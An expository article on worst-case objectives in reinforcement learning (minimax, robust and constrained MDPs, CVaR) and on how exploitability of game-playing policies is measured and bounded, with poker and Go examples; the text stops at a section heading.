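# Worst-Case Guarantees in Policies Learned by Reinforcement Learning

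## What does a worst-case objective promise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it learns to favor actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to build game players and robot controllers, and to train language models. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) explains that the policy in current systems is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters, because a network can work directly from raw inputs such as images or sensor readings.

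Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for good results on average, which is not enough for some uses. A poker program will meet opponents who look for its weaknesses, and a robot will walk on floors that differ from those in its simulator. Researchers have therefore trained agents on objectives that score a policy by its results in bad cases. Four of these objectives are relevant here: minimax play, the robust Markov decision process, the constrained Markov decision process and conditional value at risk. They protect against different things, and the constrained Markov decision process sets no worst-case bound, although safety research relies heavily on it.

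### The ordinary objective

The usual model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

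One run through the process is a trajectory, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. Transitions involve chance, and a policy may also randomise, so the return varies from run to run. The ordinary objective is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, written R(π, P). A policy can have a very high expected return and still fail badly in one run out of a hundred.

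In a game, the environment includes another player, which the designer has to supply. A common method is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

### Minimax play in games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Write J(π₁, π₂) for player 1's expected winnings when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Player 1's minimax problem is to find the policy that achieves

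max over π₁ of [ min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) ].

The inner minimum runs over every policy the rules allow the opponent, including one designed with full knowledge of π₁. A policy that attains this minimum is a best response to π₁. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite games where players may randomise, the expected payoff is the same whichever player commits first. Each such game has a single value v. Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of at least v, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from expecting more. When both players use minimax policies, neither can gain by changing only their own policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

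A trained pair of policies will rarely be an exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of the gap. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the standard one, exploitability:

exploitability = ½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ].

The first term is player 1's payoff when player 1 best-responds to π₂. The second is player 1's payoff from playing π₁ when player 2 best-responds. Subtracting the second from the first cancels any advantage that the rules give to one seat, and halving the difference averages over the two seats. The result is zero exactly when π₁ and π₂ form a Nash equilibrium.

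Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Opponent always plays | Player's wins | Player's losses | Expected result per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 (paper) | 0.3 (scissors) | 0 |
| Paper | 0.3 (scissors) | 0.4 (rock) | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.4 (rock) | 0.3 (paper) | +0.1 |

The best response is to play paper every time, and against it the player loses an average of 0.1 a game. If both players use the same policy, exploitability is ½ [0.1 − (−0.1)] = 0.1. Choosing each move with probability one third reduces exploitability to zero. Every deterministic policy in this game, such as always playing rock, has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. This is one reason learning methods that can only represent deterministic policies do badly here.

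Because J is an expectation, even an exact minimax policy can lose any single game, or a long run of them, through bad luck. It also need not do well against weak players. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. The minimax guarantee does not carry over to games with three or more players, where two players may combine against a third. It also covers only moves within the rules, so it does not protect against an opponent who tampers with what the policy observes.

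### Robust decision processes

The robust MDP replaces the opponent with uncertainty about the environment. A designer who has estimated the transition probabilities from limited data does not know them exactly. The designer therefore specifies an uncertainty set U, which contains every version of P that seems plausible, for instance all those within some distance of the estimate. The problem is then

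max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ].

The literature often describes the minimum as the choice of an adversary, "nature", who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics. The worst case here is over models of the world, and the return under each model is still an average. The objective therefore doesn't protect against bad luck within a correctly specified model, just as minimax play doesn't.

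The guarantee also does not cover dynamics outside U. Grand-Clément states that if the designer builds U from random data, the optimal policy is at least as likely to attain its promised return as U is to contain the true dynamics. A set that contains the true dynamics with 95 percent probability therefore gives a guarantee that holds with at least 95 percent probability. A larger set makes the guarantee more likely to hold but lowers the promised return, because the worst case is chosen from more possible dynamics.

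For general uncertainty sets, even convex ones, computing the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The usual remedy is to assume rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities out of each state can vary independently of those out of other states. The worst case can then be computed efficiently in problems with finitely many states. If the real uncertainties are linked, as when one unknown friction coefficient affects every step of a robot's walk, a rectangular set that covers them also includes combinations that could never occur together, which makes the guaranteed return lower than necessary.

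### Limits on cost

Designers often want to keep some harm below a limit while the agent pursues its reward. The constrained MDP adds a second signal, the cost, to the model. With R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ and C(τ) for its total cost, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the problem as

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where E denotes the average over the trajectories that the policy produces and κ is the limit. There is no inner minimum in this formula. Nature does not choose the dynamics, no opponent moves, and the cost on the left of the limit is an average. A policy that satisfies the constraint may exceed κ in a large share of its runs, provided that cheap runs make up for them. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which applies the model to a chemical process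 with a maximum temperature, is explicit that the formulation gives only statistical guarantees and leaves individual violations possible.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how a limit on every episode differs from a limit on the average. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves it where it was, or go right, which ends the episode. Suppose the limit is five units of damage. If the limit must hold in every episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If only the average must stay within five, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step is also optimal. Both policies average five units of reward and five of damage, so they are equally good solutions to the constrained MDP. But the damage under the randomising policy has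 no upper limit. The chance of more than five units is (5/6)⁶, about 33 percent, and the chance of more than ten is about 13 percent.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes limits on expected cost from two stricter formulations, which limit the probability that total cost passes a threshold or set a limit that must hold at every time step. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study a budget that the agent must never exceed. Their example is a car's fuel, because the car can't run once its tank is empty, even if its expected fuel use is within the budget. They prove that optimal policies under expectation or probability limits can exceed such a budget by an arbitrarily large amount. Lowering the average limit to leave a margin does not solve the problem, because the resulting policy can give up an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

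Researchers keep using average limits partly because they require less computation. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy that never overruns its budget is NP-hard even with a single state and two actions, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. Such a policy must also track how much of the budget it has spent. Average limits fit standard methods far more easily but give a weaker guarantee.

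### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, addresses luck directly. Choose a fraction α, such as 5 percent. The CVaR of a policy's return is the expected return over the worst-performing α share of trajectories, as *Return Capping* (2025) describes it. For a return Z with a continuous distribution,

CVaR = E[ Z | Z ≤ q ],

where q is the value that Z falls below with probability α. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks toward 0 it approaches the single worst outcome, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) notes. The choice of α thus sets how pessimistic the objective is.

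CVaR is also connected to the robust MDP. Grand-Clément shows that it equals the worst expected return when an adversary can reweight the trajectories, making each one at most 1/α times as likely as before. With α at 5 percent, the adversary can multiply the probability of any disaster by up to twenty. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that this limit applies to the whole trajectory, so a large distortion early in a run leaves less room for distortion later. Some methods reapply CVaR at every step instead. That version is easier to solve and amounts to a rectangular robust MDP, but its score can depend on when rewards arrive as well as on how the total varies.

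CVaR gives no protection against events that the simulator leaves out, because a trajectory with probability zero under the training model still has probability zero after multiplication by twenty. CVaR also averages over the worst 5 percent of outcomes, so an outcome that occurs once in ten thousand runs can be very bad without changing that average much.

### Three claims that people run together

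In a paper or press release, the terms "minimax agent", "robust" and "safe" can each stand for any of three claims about a system.

A policy that exactly solves a worst-case objective is guaranteed to have the property that the objective specifies. For example, the uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors cannot lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee is a mathematical fact and does not depend on training an agent.

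**The algorithm converges to a solution.** Given enough rounds and exact calculation at each one, a training method approaches the exact answer. This guarantee may apply only to the average of the policies produced during training, not to the latest one. In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each round computes a best response to the average of all earlier policies, and the exploitability of that average falls to zero. To play the average, the agent draws one of its past policies at random at the start of each game and keeps to it until the end. However long training has run, the latest policy in rock-paper-scissors can still be "always paper", which loses every game to scissors. Rudolph and colleagues point out that simple self-play lacks even the guarantee for the average, because methods that adjust a policy step by step toward higher reward generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically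 in games with hidden information. Similarly, Castellano and colleagues observe that commonly used methods for cost limits typically reach the limit only in the long run and may violate it an unbounded number of times on the way.

**This trained network satisfies the guarantee.** This claim is about one set of parameters, produced by a training run of finite length. The classical convergence proofs concern tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for every situation. A network has to generalise to situations that never occurred in training, which are the great majority in large games. Steps that the proofs treat as exact, such as computing the best response, also become approximate. Errors in rarely visited situations hardly affect average results, so good average results are little evidence that the network handles those situations well, and an adversary can steer play toward them.

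The first two claims give a reason to try the method, but they do not imply the third, which needs separate evidence.

### What the attacker may do

A claim about the worst case is incomplete until it specifies who or what produces the worst case. The threat model defines what an attacker may see, what it may change, and how much computing time and how many practice games it may use. Some attackers can read the parameters of the victim (the fixed policy under attack), while others can only watch it play. An attacker might act by making moves in a game, pushing a robot or altering the victim's sensor readings.

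Small differences in these terms can change the answer completely. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and nature decides which is which. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9.

- If nature must decide once, before the run starts, the agent can toss a coin on its first turn, see what happens, and pick the good action ever after. It guarantees itself an expected return of about 4.3.
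- If nature may decide again before every turn, the lesson of the first turn is worthless. The best the agent can do is toss a coin each time, for about 2.4.
- If nature may decide after it sees each action, the agent gets 0.

All three threat models have the same two possible worlds and differ only in when nature chooses between them. A guarantee of 4.3 would be correct under the first model and badly wrong under the other two.

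Exploitability assumes a threat model in which the opponent knows the victim's policy completely and has unlimited computing power, but makes only legal moves and sees only what the rules allow. Most real attackers have far less computing power, but some have other powers that exploitability leaves out, such as access to the victim's inputs.

### Evidence about a finished policy

Researchers test the claim about a particular network by attacking the network, measuring its worst case exactly, or proving a bound on it.

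An attack searches for an opponent or a disturbance that makes the policy fail, often by training a second network against it. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but the result can mislead if the attacker used powers outside the threat model, if the attack exploited a quirk in the scoring, or if the sample of games was too small to rule out luck. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the policy may be sound, or the search may have been too short or badly suited to the defence. An adaptive attack, which is built or trained against the specific system, reduces that doubt but does not remove it.

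Exact measurement computes the best response itself and so returns the true exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do this in under two minutes for five games with millions of distinct situations each, including versions of Liar's Dice and of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. The result can still mislead when applied to other games. In the very small games used in earlier work, such as the toy poker game Leduc hold'em, an agent meets the same few situations repeatedly and needs near-perfect precision in them, whereas success in a large game depends on playing reasonably in situations the agent has never seen. A good score in a small game is therefore weak evidence about performance in a large one. For the largest games, nobody can compute exploitability exactly.

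A proof, or certificate, establishes that no opponent or disturbance within the stated assumptions can push the result past a bound. When a problem is too large for exact measurement, only a proof covers the cases nobody thought to try. Proofs usually err by overestimating what could go wrong, so a policy that is in fact safe may receive a weak bound or none. Errors in the assumptions are more dangerous. If the real dynamics fall outside the uncertainty set, or the deployed software differs from the model that the proof describes, the certificate is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the system in use. Some certificates are statistical, and bounds issued at 99 percent confidence may be wrong in up to one case in a hundred even when every assumption holds.

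## How is exploitability measured?

Measuring exploitability means finding a best response to a fixed policy. In small and medium-sized games, a program can compute one exactly. In no-limit poker or Go, exact computation is infeasible, so researchers build the strongest opponent they can and report how much it wins. The true exploitability is at least that high and may be much higher.

### Working backward through the game

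A game tree has a node for every state the game can reach and a branch for every move or random event. When the players can see everything, finding a best response is simple. A program starts at the ends of the game, where the rules fix the payoffs, and works backward. At the responder's turns, it takes the move with the highest value. At the fixed policy's turns and at random events such as card deals, it averages the values of the branches, weighted by their probabilities.

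Hidden information complicates this because a poker player cannot distinguish between states that differ only in the opponent's cards, and so must act the same way in all of them. Game theorists call such a group of states an information set, or information state. To find the best action for an information set, the program weights each state in it by the probability that chance and the fixed policy's earlier choices lead to that state. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) call these weights reach probabilities.

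In a small poker game, two players each put one chip in the pot. The fixed policy receives a high or a low card with equal probability, and the responder always holds a middle card. The policy can check, in which case the players compare cards, or it can bet one more chip. After a bet, the responder either folds and loses its chip or calls by matching the bet. Suppose the policy bets with every high card and half of its low cards.

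When the responder sees a bet, the high card has a reach probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the low card 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Calling loses two chips to the high card and wins two from the low card, so it is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Folding loses one chip either way and is worth −0.75, so the best response is to call. The policy checks only with a low card, which happens a quarter of the time and adds 0.25 for the responder. The responder's total is −0.25, so the policy wins a quarter of a chip per hand against its best response. An equilibrium policy, which bets with only a third of its low cards, would win a third of a chip. The policy's extra bluffing therefore reduces its winnings by one twelfth of a chip per hand.

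A program that chose the best action in each state separately would have the responder fold against high cards and call against low ones. It would compute a gain of 0.25 for the responder, which no player could achieve without seeing the other card.

### Why large games are expensive

This calculation visits every state once, and the number of states multiplies with each extra turn. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Johanson and colleagues point out that a computer examining three billion states a second would need ten years to visit them all.

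They reduced this to 76 days of work for one processor, or just over a day for 72. The main saving came from traversing a tree that contains only public events, which are the bets and the face-up cards. A player in hold'em can have any of 1,326 private hands. At each public state, the program keeps one list of reach probabilities for every hand the player using the fixed policy might hold, and it reuses that list for every hand the responder might hold. The researchers estimate that this change alone made the computation about 110 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as one made the tree another 21.5 times smaller, and a quicker way to compare hands at the end of the game made that step 7.7 times faster.

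The sequence form compresses a game in another way. It describes a policy by assigning a number to each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities with which the policy takes them. Chance and the other player's moves go into a separate payoff matrix A. If x and y are the lists of these numbers for players 1 and 2, player 1's expected payoff is xᵀAy. Rudolph and colleagues compute exploitability from the sequence form in three steps.

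1. Convert both policies to x and y, which takes time and memory proportional to the number of information states.
2. Compute Ay and −Aᵀx. These lists give the value of each of a player's action sequences against the other player's fixed policy.
3. Work backward through each player's own information states, choosing the best action at each. Add the two resulting values and halve the sum.

In the small poker game, the responder's list would contain −0.5 for calling, −0.75 for folding and 0.25 for the hands that end without a decision. The third step is then only to compare the values for calling and folding.

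Phantom tic-tac-toe, one of the hidden-move games studied, has about 20 billion states but only 6 million information states. The payoff matrix would still be too large to store, so the program generates entries as needed and divides the work by the game's first two moves. On one machine with 256 gigabytes of memory, the best-response calculation took 27 seconds, while OpenSpiel, the standard research library, ran out of memory. That speed made it practical to score 7,000 training runs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses exact sequence-form best responses to evaluate game-playing programs.

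Such reductions in computation are not enough for no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes and the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Poker researchers long worked around the problem by solving a simplified game that groups similar hands together. Exploitability within the simplified game is easy to compute, but it can be misleading. When Johanson and colleagues tracked two limit hold'em strategies during training, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

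### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an attack that takes little computation. The attacker needs the probability that the victim would take each action with each possible hand. It then plays ordinary hands of poker as follows.

1. At the deal, treat every hand the victim could hold as equally likely.
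2. After each action by the victim, multiply each hand's probability by the chance that the victim would have taken that action with it, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
3. At the attacker's turn, calculate the chance of winning against this range of hands by dealing out every possible set of remaining cards.
4. Estimate the value of calling and of each bet on a fixed list. The estimate assumes that the victim may fold immediately after a bet and that otherwise neither player bets again.
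5. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if none is above zero.

The result is the attacker's average winnings over many hands, given in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including those that finished second and third in 2016.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
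|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Against a well-informed opponent, each program loses more than four times the 750 units it would lose by folding every hand, even though fewer than 24 units separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches.

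How much the attacker wins depends heavily on its settings. Against Hyperborean 2013, local best response won eight times as much with the same 56 bet sizes when it only checked or called in the first two rounds. The method is greedy and bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, even when waiting for more cards would be better. Against a victim that always calls, the best response waits for the last card and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it could not bet until the third.

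### Learned best responses

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) introduced ISMCTS-BR, which replaces the poker-specific rule with a trained neural network and a deeper search. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the environment, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose exact solution is a best response.

1. At the attacker's turn, draw a possible hidden state, such as the victim's cards, with the probability implied by the victim's policy and its actions so far.
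2. Play forward from that state in simulation. The victim's policy supplies its moves, and a search rule picks the attacker's moves by balancing those that look good against those it has tried less.
3. When the simulation reaches a new position, use the network to estimate its value, and update the estimates for the moves that led there.
4. After many simulations, choose a move according to how often the search selected it.
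5. After the game, train the network to predict the result and the search's choices, and repeat with the improved network.

The researchers first tested the method where they knew the value of the exact best response. Against near-equilibrium policies in seven small games, it recovered between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of that value. Against a player making random moves in limit hold'em, it recovered about 90 percent, compared with 65 percent for local best response. Each experiment used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network.

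More computation did not always produce a stronger attack. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This was more than local best response won when it could bet in every round, but less than a third of the 4,020 that Lisý and Bowling obtained by using poker knowledge to make their attacker wait before betting.

The researchers also attacked Go programs trained with AlphaZero, a self-play method from DeepMind. An attacker trained only against the full-strength victims won roughly 20 percent of games against one version and 40 percent against another. They then trained an attacker in stages, first against a victim that ran one search simulation per move, then against one that ran 10, and so on up to the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90 percent. Stopping at the first result would have greatly underestimated how exploitable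 the programs were.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning exploiters

The simplest approach uses no special search. The researcher freezes the victim, makes it part of the game environment, trains an attacker with a standard algorithm to maximise winnings against it, and measures the trained attacker over fresh games. The method is easy to apply to new games because the attacker only needs to play against the victim, not see its action probabilities. However, the attacker has to discover every weakness by trial and error. The researcher also has to train a new attacker for each victim, which Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, identify as a barrier to using learned best responses in real time.

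*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses exploiters of this kind in games with thousands of agents to estimate how much one agent can gain by deviating while the rest keep to the trained policy. It trains three exploiters from different random starting parameters, each for 50,000 practice runs. Two use the standard algorithms REINFORCE and PPO, and the third looks one step ahead with a learned value estimate. The paper averages the best exploiter's results over 1,000 episodes and calls the outcome "estimated exploitability" to make clear that it is a lower bound.

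### Why a failed attack proves little

The lower bound follows from the definition of a best response. If the victim plays π₁ and an attacker plays some legal policy β, then

min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ≤ J(π₁, β).

The worst result of the victim, π₁, can't be better than its result against β, because β is one of the opponents included in the minimum. This is true however the researcher found β and however crude it is. But if β wins little, π₁ could still do much worse against another opponent.

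Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that distinguished every possible hand but was built for only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. When limited to those bets, local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while an exact best response won 90. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403, because the program responded badly to bet sizes it wasn't built for. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the program was winning comfortably.

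A search that looks a fixed number of moves ahead can miss weaknesses that appear later. Milec and colleagues imagine an opponent who always resigns some number of moves after hearing a particular phrase. A search that stops one move before the resignation and assumes sound play afterward will never find this weakness.

### What a credible report needs

A low exploitability estimate is more convincing the harder the attack tried to raise it. The attack should be adapted to the policy being tested, as the well-known attacks on the Go program KataGo were, because an opponent built to beat a different program tests little. The Slumbot and Go results also suggest trying more than one kind of attack and more than one training schedule, since changing either one changed the estimate several-fold. It helps to run the same attacker on policies whose exploitability is already known, as Timbers and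 colleagues did, because an attacker that misses known weaknesses will probably miss unknown ones.

The report should also state how much computation the attacker used and what information it had. Local best response needs the victim's action probabilities for every possible hand, which a casino opponent would not have. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an adversary without the complete strategy could win the full amount from even the least exploitable program they measured. Limited access can therefore justify a lower practical estimate of risk, but the report must then state that the estimate depends on keeping the policy secret.

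Training can also fail by chance, so a single attacker trained from one set of random starting parameters is weak evidence. Each attacker gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, so a researcher who trains several should report the strongest, measured on games that were not used to select it. Starting play from different positions can expose other weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for a simulated football agent with a method called MADRID, which divides the pitch into 160 areas by ball position and searches each for situations where the agent does much worse than a reference policy. These situations reveal faults in the agent, but they don't directly measure exploitability, because an opponent may be unable to bring them about in a normal match.

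Finally, results from sampled games need confidence intervals. Lisý and Bowling averaged over 100,000 hands and had the players swap seats and replay each deal to reduce the effect of luck, but most of their 95 percent intervals still extended 50 to 160 units on either side of the average. These intervals account for luck in the games, but not for the attacker's skill. In the example above, the interval around the loss of 536 was plus or minus 87, which is far from the true best response's gain of 90.

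### Why win rates and Elo ratings are not enough

Playing programs against one another takes much less computation than searching for a best response, and most competitions rank their entrants this way. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, turns the results into one rating per player. It raises or lowers the rating after each game, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

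Rating systems such as Elo, which give each player a single number, cannot represent cycles in which each player beats one rival and loses to another. Suppose four policies play a rock-paper-scissors tournament: always rock, always paper, always scissors, and the uniform policy. Each of the first three beats one rival, loses to another, and breaks even with the uniform policy. All four earn the same rating, yet the first three have the maximum exploitability of 1 and the uniform policy has zero. If nine more copies of "always rock" enter, "always paper" gets the highest rating even though it plays the same way as before. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists both this sensitivity to copies and the inability to handle cycles among Elo's known defects.

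Cycles occur in real games too. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) notes that some types of deck in the card game Hearthstone reliably beat others, which makes a single rating hard to interpret. Ratings with several numbers per player can represent such cycles, but they still describe only the players in the pool.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that Elo often predicts the results of real games better than more complex models do, even where its assumptions fail, particularly when each player has played few games. It also warns that Elo can rank players inconsistently, depending on who plays whom. These predictions cover matches among existing players, whereas exploitability depends on how a policy does against the worst opponent that anyone could build for it.

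Johanson and colleagues' exact measurements of entrants to the 2010 poker competition show the gap between the two. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Result against the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | 0 | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |

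The five programs' match results are almost level, but their exploitability varies threefold. The top-ranked program was more than twice as exploitable as two of the programs it narrowly beat or tied. PULPO, the most exploitable of the five, won the part of the competition scored by total winnings against all entrants, because its designers had accepted more exploitability to win more from weak opponents.

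Timbers and colleagues saw a similar reversal in Go when they compared two versions of AlphaZero. The weaker version won only 23 percent of its games against the stronger one, but their attacker beat it less often, 20 percent of the time compared with 40. The attacker's win rates are lower bounds, and staged training later improved on the attack, so this ranking is less certain than the one in limit poker, where the best responses were exact.

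## How much of the guarantee should approximation cost in theory?

Researchers measure exploitability after training, but theory can bound a policy's worst case in advance, given a limit on the size of the errors that training leaves. Such bounds exist for self-play, for policies based on learned values and for poker programs that search during play. They are difficult to apply to neural networks, because training reduces the average error but can leave large individual errors for an opponent to find.

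### Regret and the average policy

Many game-playing algorithms work in rounds. In round t, player 1 uses policy xₜ and player 2 uses policy yₜ, and then both adjust. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have won in total by using the best single policy in every round. With J for player 1's expected winnings, and sums running over all T rounds,

R₁ = max over x of Σ J(x, yₜ) − Σ J(xₜ, yₜ)

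R₂ = Σ J(xₜ, yₜ) − min over y of Σ J(xₜ, y).

Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs that the players actually received:

R₁ + R₂ = max over x of Σ J(x, yₜ) − min over y of Σ J(xₜ, y).

Now let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average policies, which, as in fictitious play, draw one of the T policies at random for each whole game. Playing against ȳ gives the average of the results against each yₜ, so the first sum equals T × J(x, ȳ). The second equals T × J(x̄, y). The right-hand side is therefore 2T times the exploitability of the average policies, which gives

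exploitability of (x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂) / 2T.

*Equivalence Analysis between Counterfactual Regret Minimization and Online Mirror Descent* (2021) describes this result as well known, and omits the 2 because it sums over the two seats instead of averaging over them.

The formula applies to the average policies x̄ and ȳ but not to the last policies, so a designer who keeps only the last network has no guarantee from it. For example, suppose two players play three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and both choose rock, then paper, then scissors. Every round is a tie, and no fixed choice would have done better than break even over the three rounds, so both regrets are zero. The average policies are uniform and have zero exploitability, but the final policies are "always scissors", which has the maximum exploitability of 1.

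To average the policies correctly, each policy's action probabilities in a situation must be weighted by that policy's own probability of reaching it, as *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) sets out. Suppose one policy always reaches a certain situation and goes left there, while another reaches it in a tenth of games and goes right. The correct average goes left with probability 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, whereas weighting the two policies equally would give 50 percent. To play the average, a designer can store every network from training or train one more network to imitate it, which adds an imitation error that the formula leaves out.

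Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the standard way to make regret small in poker. It keeps a separate regret for each action in each information set and chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which approximates CFR with neural networks, notes that exploitability under exact CFR falls in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof bounds the total regret by the sum of the regrets over all information sets. This bound is of little use once a network estimates the regrets. In phantom tic-tac-toe, which has 6 million information sets, a leftover regret of one millionth in each would allow a total of 6, more than the whole range of payoffs in the game.

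The formula also assumes that both players update at once, but in some programs they take turns. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) describes an example by Farina and colleagues in which players who take turns have no regret while their exploitability stays constant. The paper corrects the bound by adding a term, which does not weaken the bound if each new policy for player 1 does at least as well as the old one against player 2's current policy.

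Even with the right timing, a training log is not enough to determine the regret, because the maximum in R₁ is over all of player 1's policies. Computing that maximum means finding a best response to ȳ, the same calculation needed to measure exploitability, and this is infeasible in a large game.

### Acting on approximate values

Other methods learn a value function, which estimates the discounted return that the best policy could obtain from each state. The agent then acts greedily, taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. For estimates that are wrong by at most ε in every state, Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* tightened Dimitri Bertsekas's earlier bound on how much return the agent can lose.

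1. Take the state where the greedy agent loses most compared with the best policy, and call that loss L.
2. The agent prefers some action b to the best action a only if b looks at least as good. The estimate for a can be ε too low and the estimate for b ε too high. Both errors concern the next state, so the discount factor shrinks them, and the mistake costs at most 2γε.
3. From the next state onward, the agent loses at most L again, which is worth γL now.
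4. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, or 198 times the error in the values. With γ = 0.9 it would be only 0.18, because the agent looks less far ahead and small mistakes add up over fewer steps. Whether 1.98 is a large loss depends on the task. If an agent can earn up to 1 at every step, its best possible return is 100, and a loss of 1.98 would be about 2 percent of that. In a game that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, 1.98 is almost the whole difference between always winning and always losing.

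Lagoudakis and Parr (2013) extended this kind of bound in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* to games in which two players act at the same time in a changing environment. The agent solves a small matrix game in each state instead of picking the single best action. They note that the bound is tight, so improving it requires further assumptions about the problem. They also call their results "more motivational than practical", since small errors can have large effects and nobody can check the required condition in a large game.

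ε is hard to check because it measures how far the estimates are from the optimal values, which are unknown. The residual, which is how much the estimates change after one more round of updating, can be used instead. According to Grand-Clément, a residual below ε(1 − γ) in every state ensures that the error is below ε. In the example above, every residual would have to be below 0.0001. Lagoudakis and Parr consider it essentially impossible to compute the largest residual over a large state space.

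The bound also assumes that the agent finds the greedy action exactly. If the chosen action's estimated value is up to δ below that of the best action, the loss can grow by another δ/(1 − γ), as the online notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* show. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that adds up to 1. Many deep learning systems have this additional error because they use one network to estimate values and another to choose actions.

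### Rectangularity and the robust version

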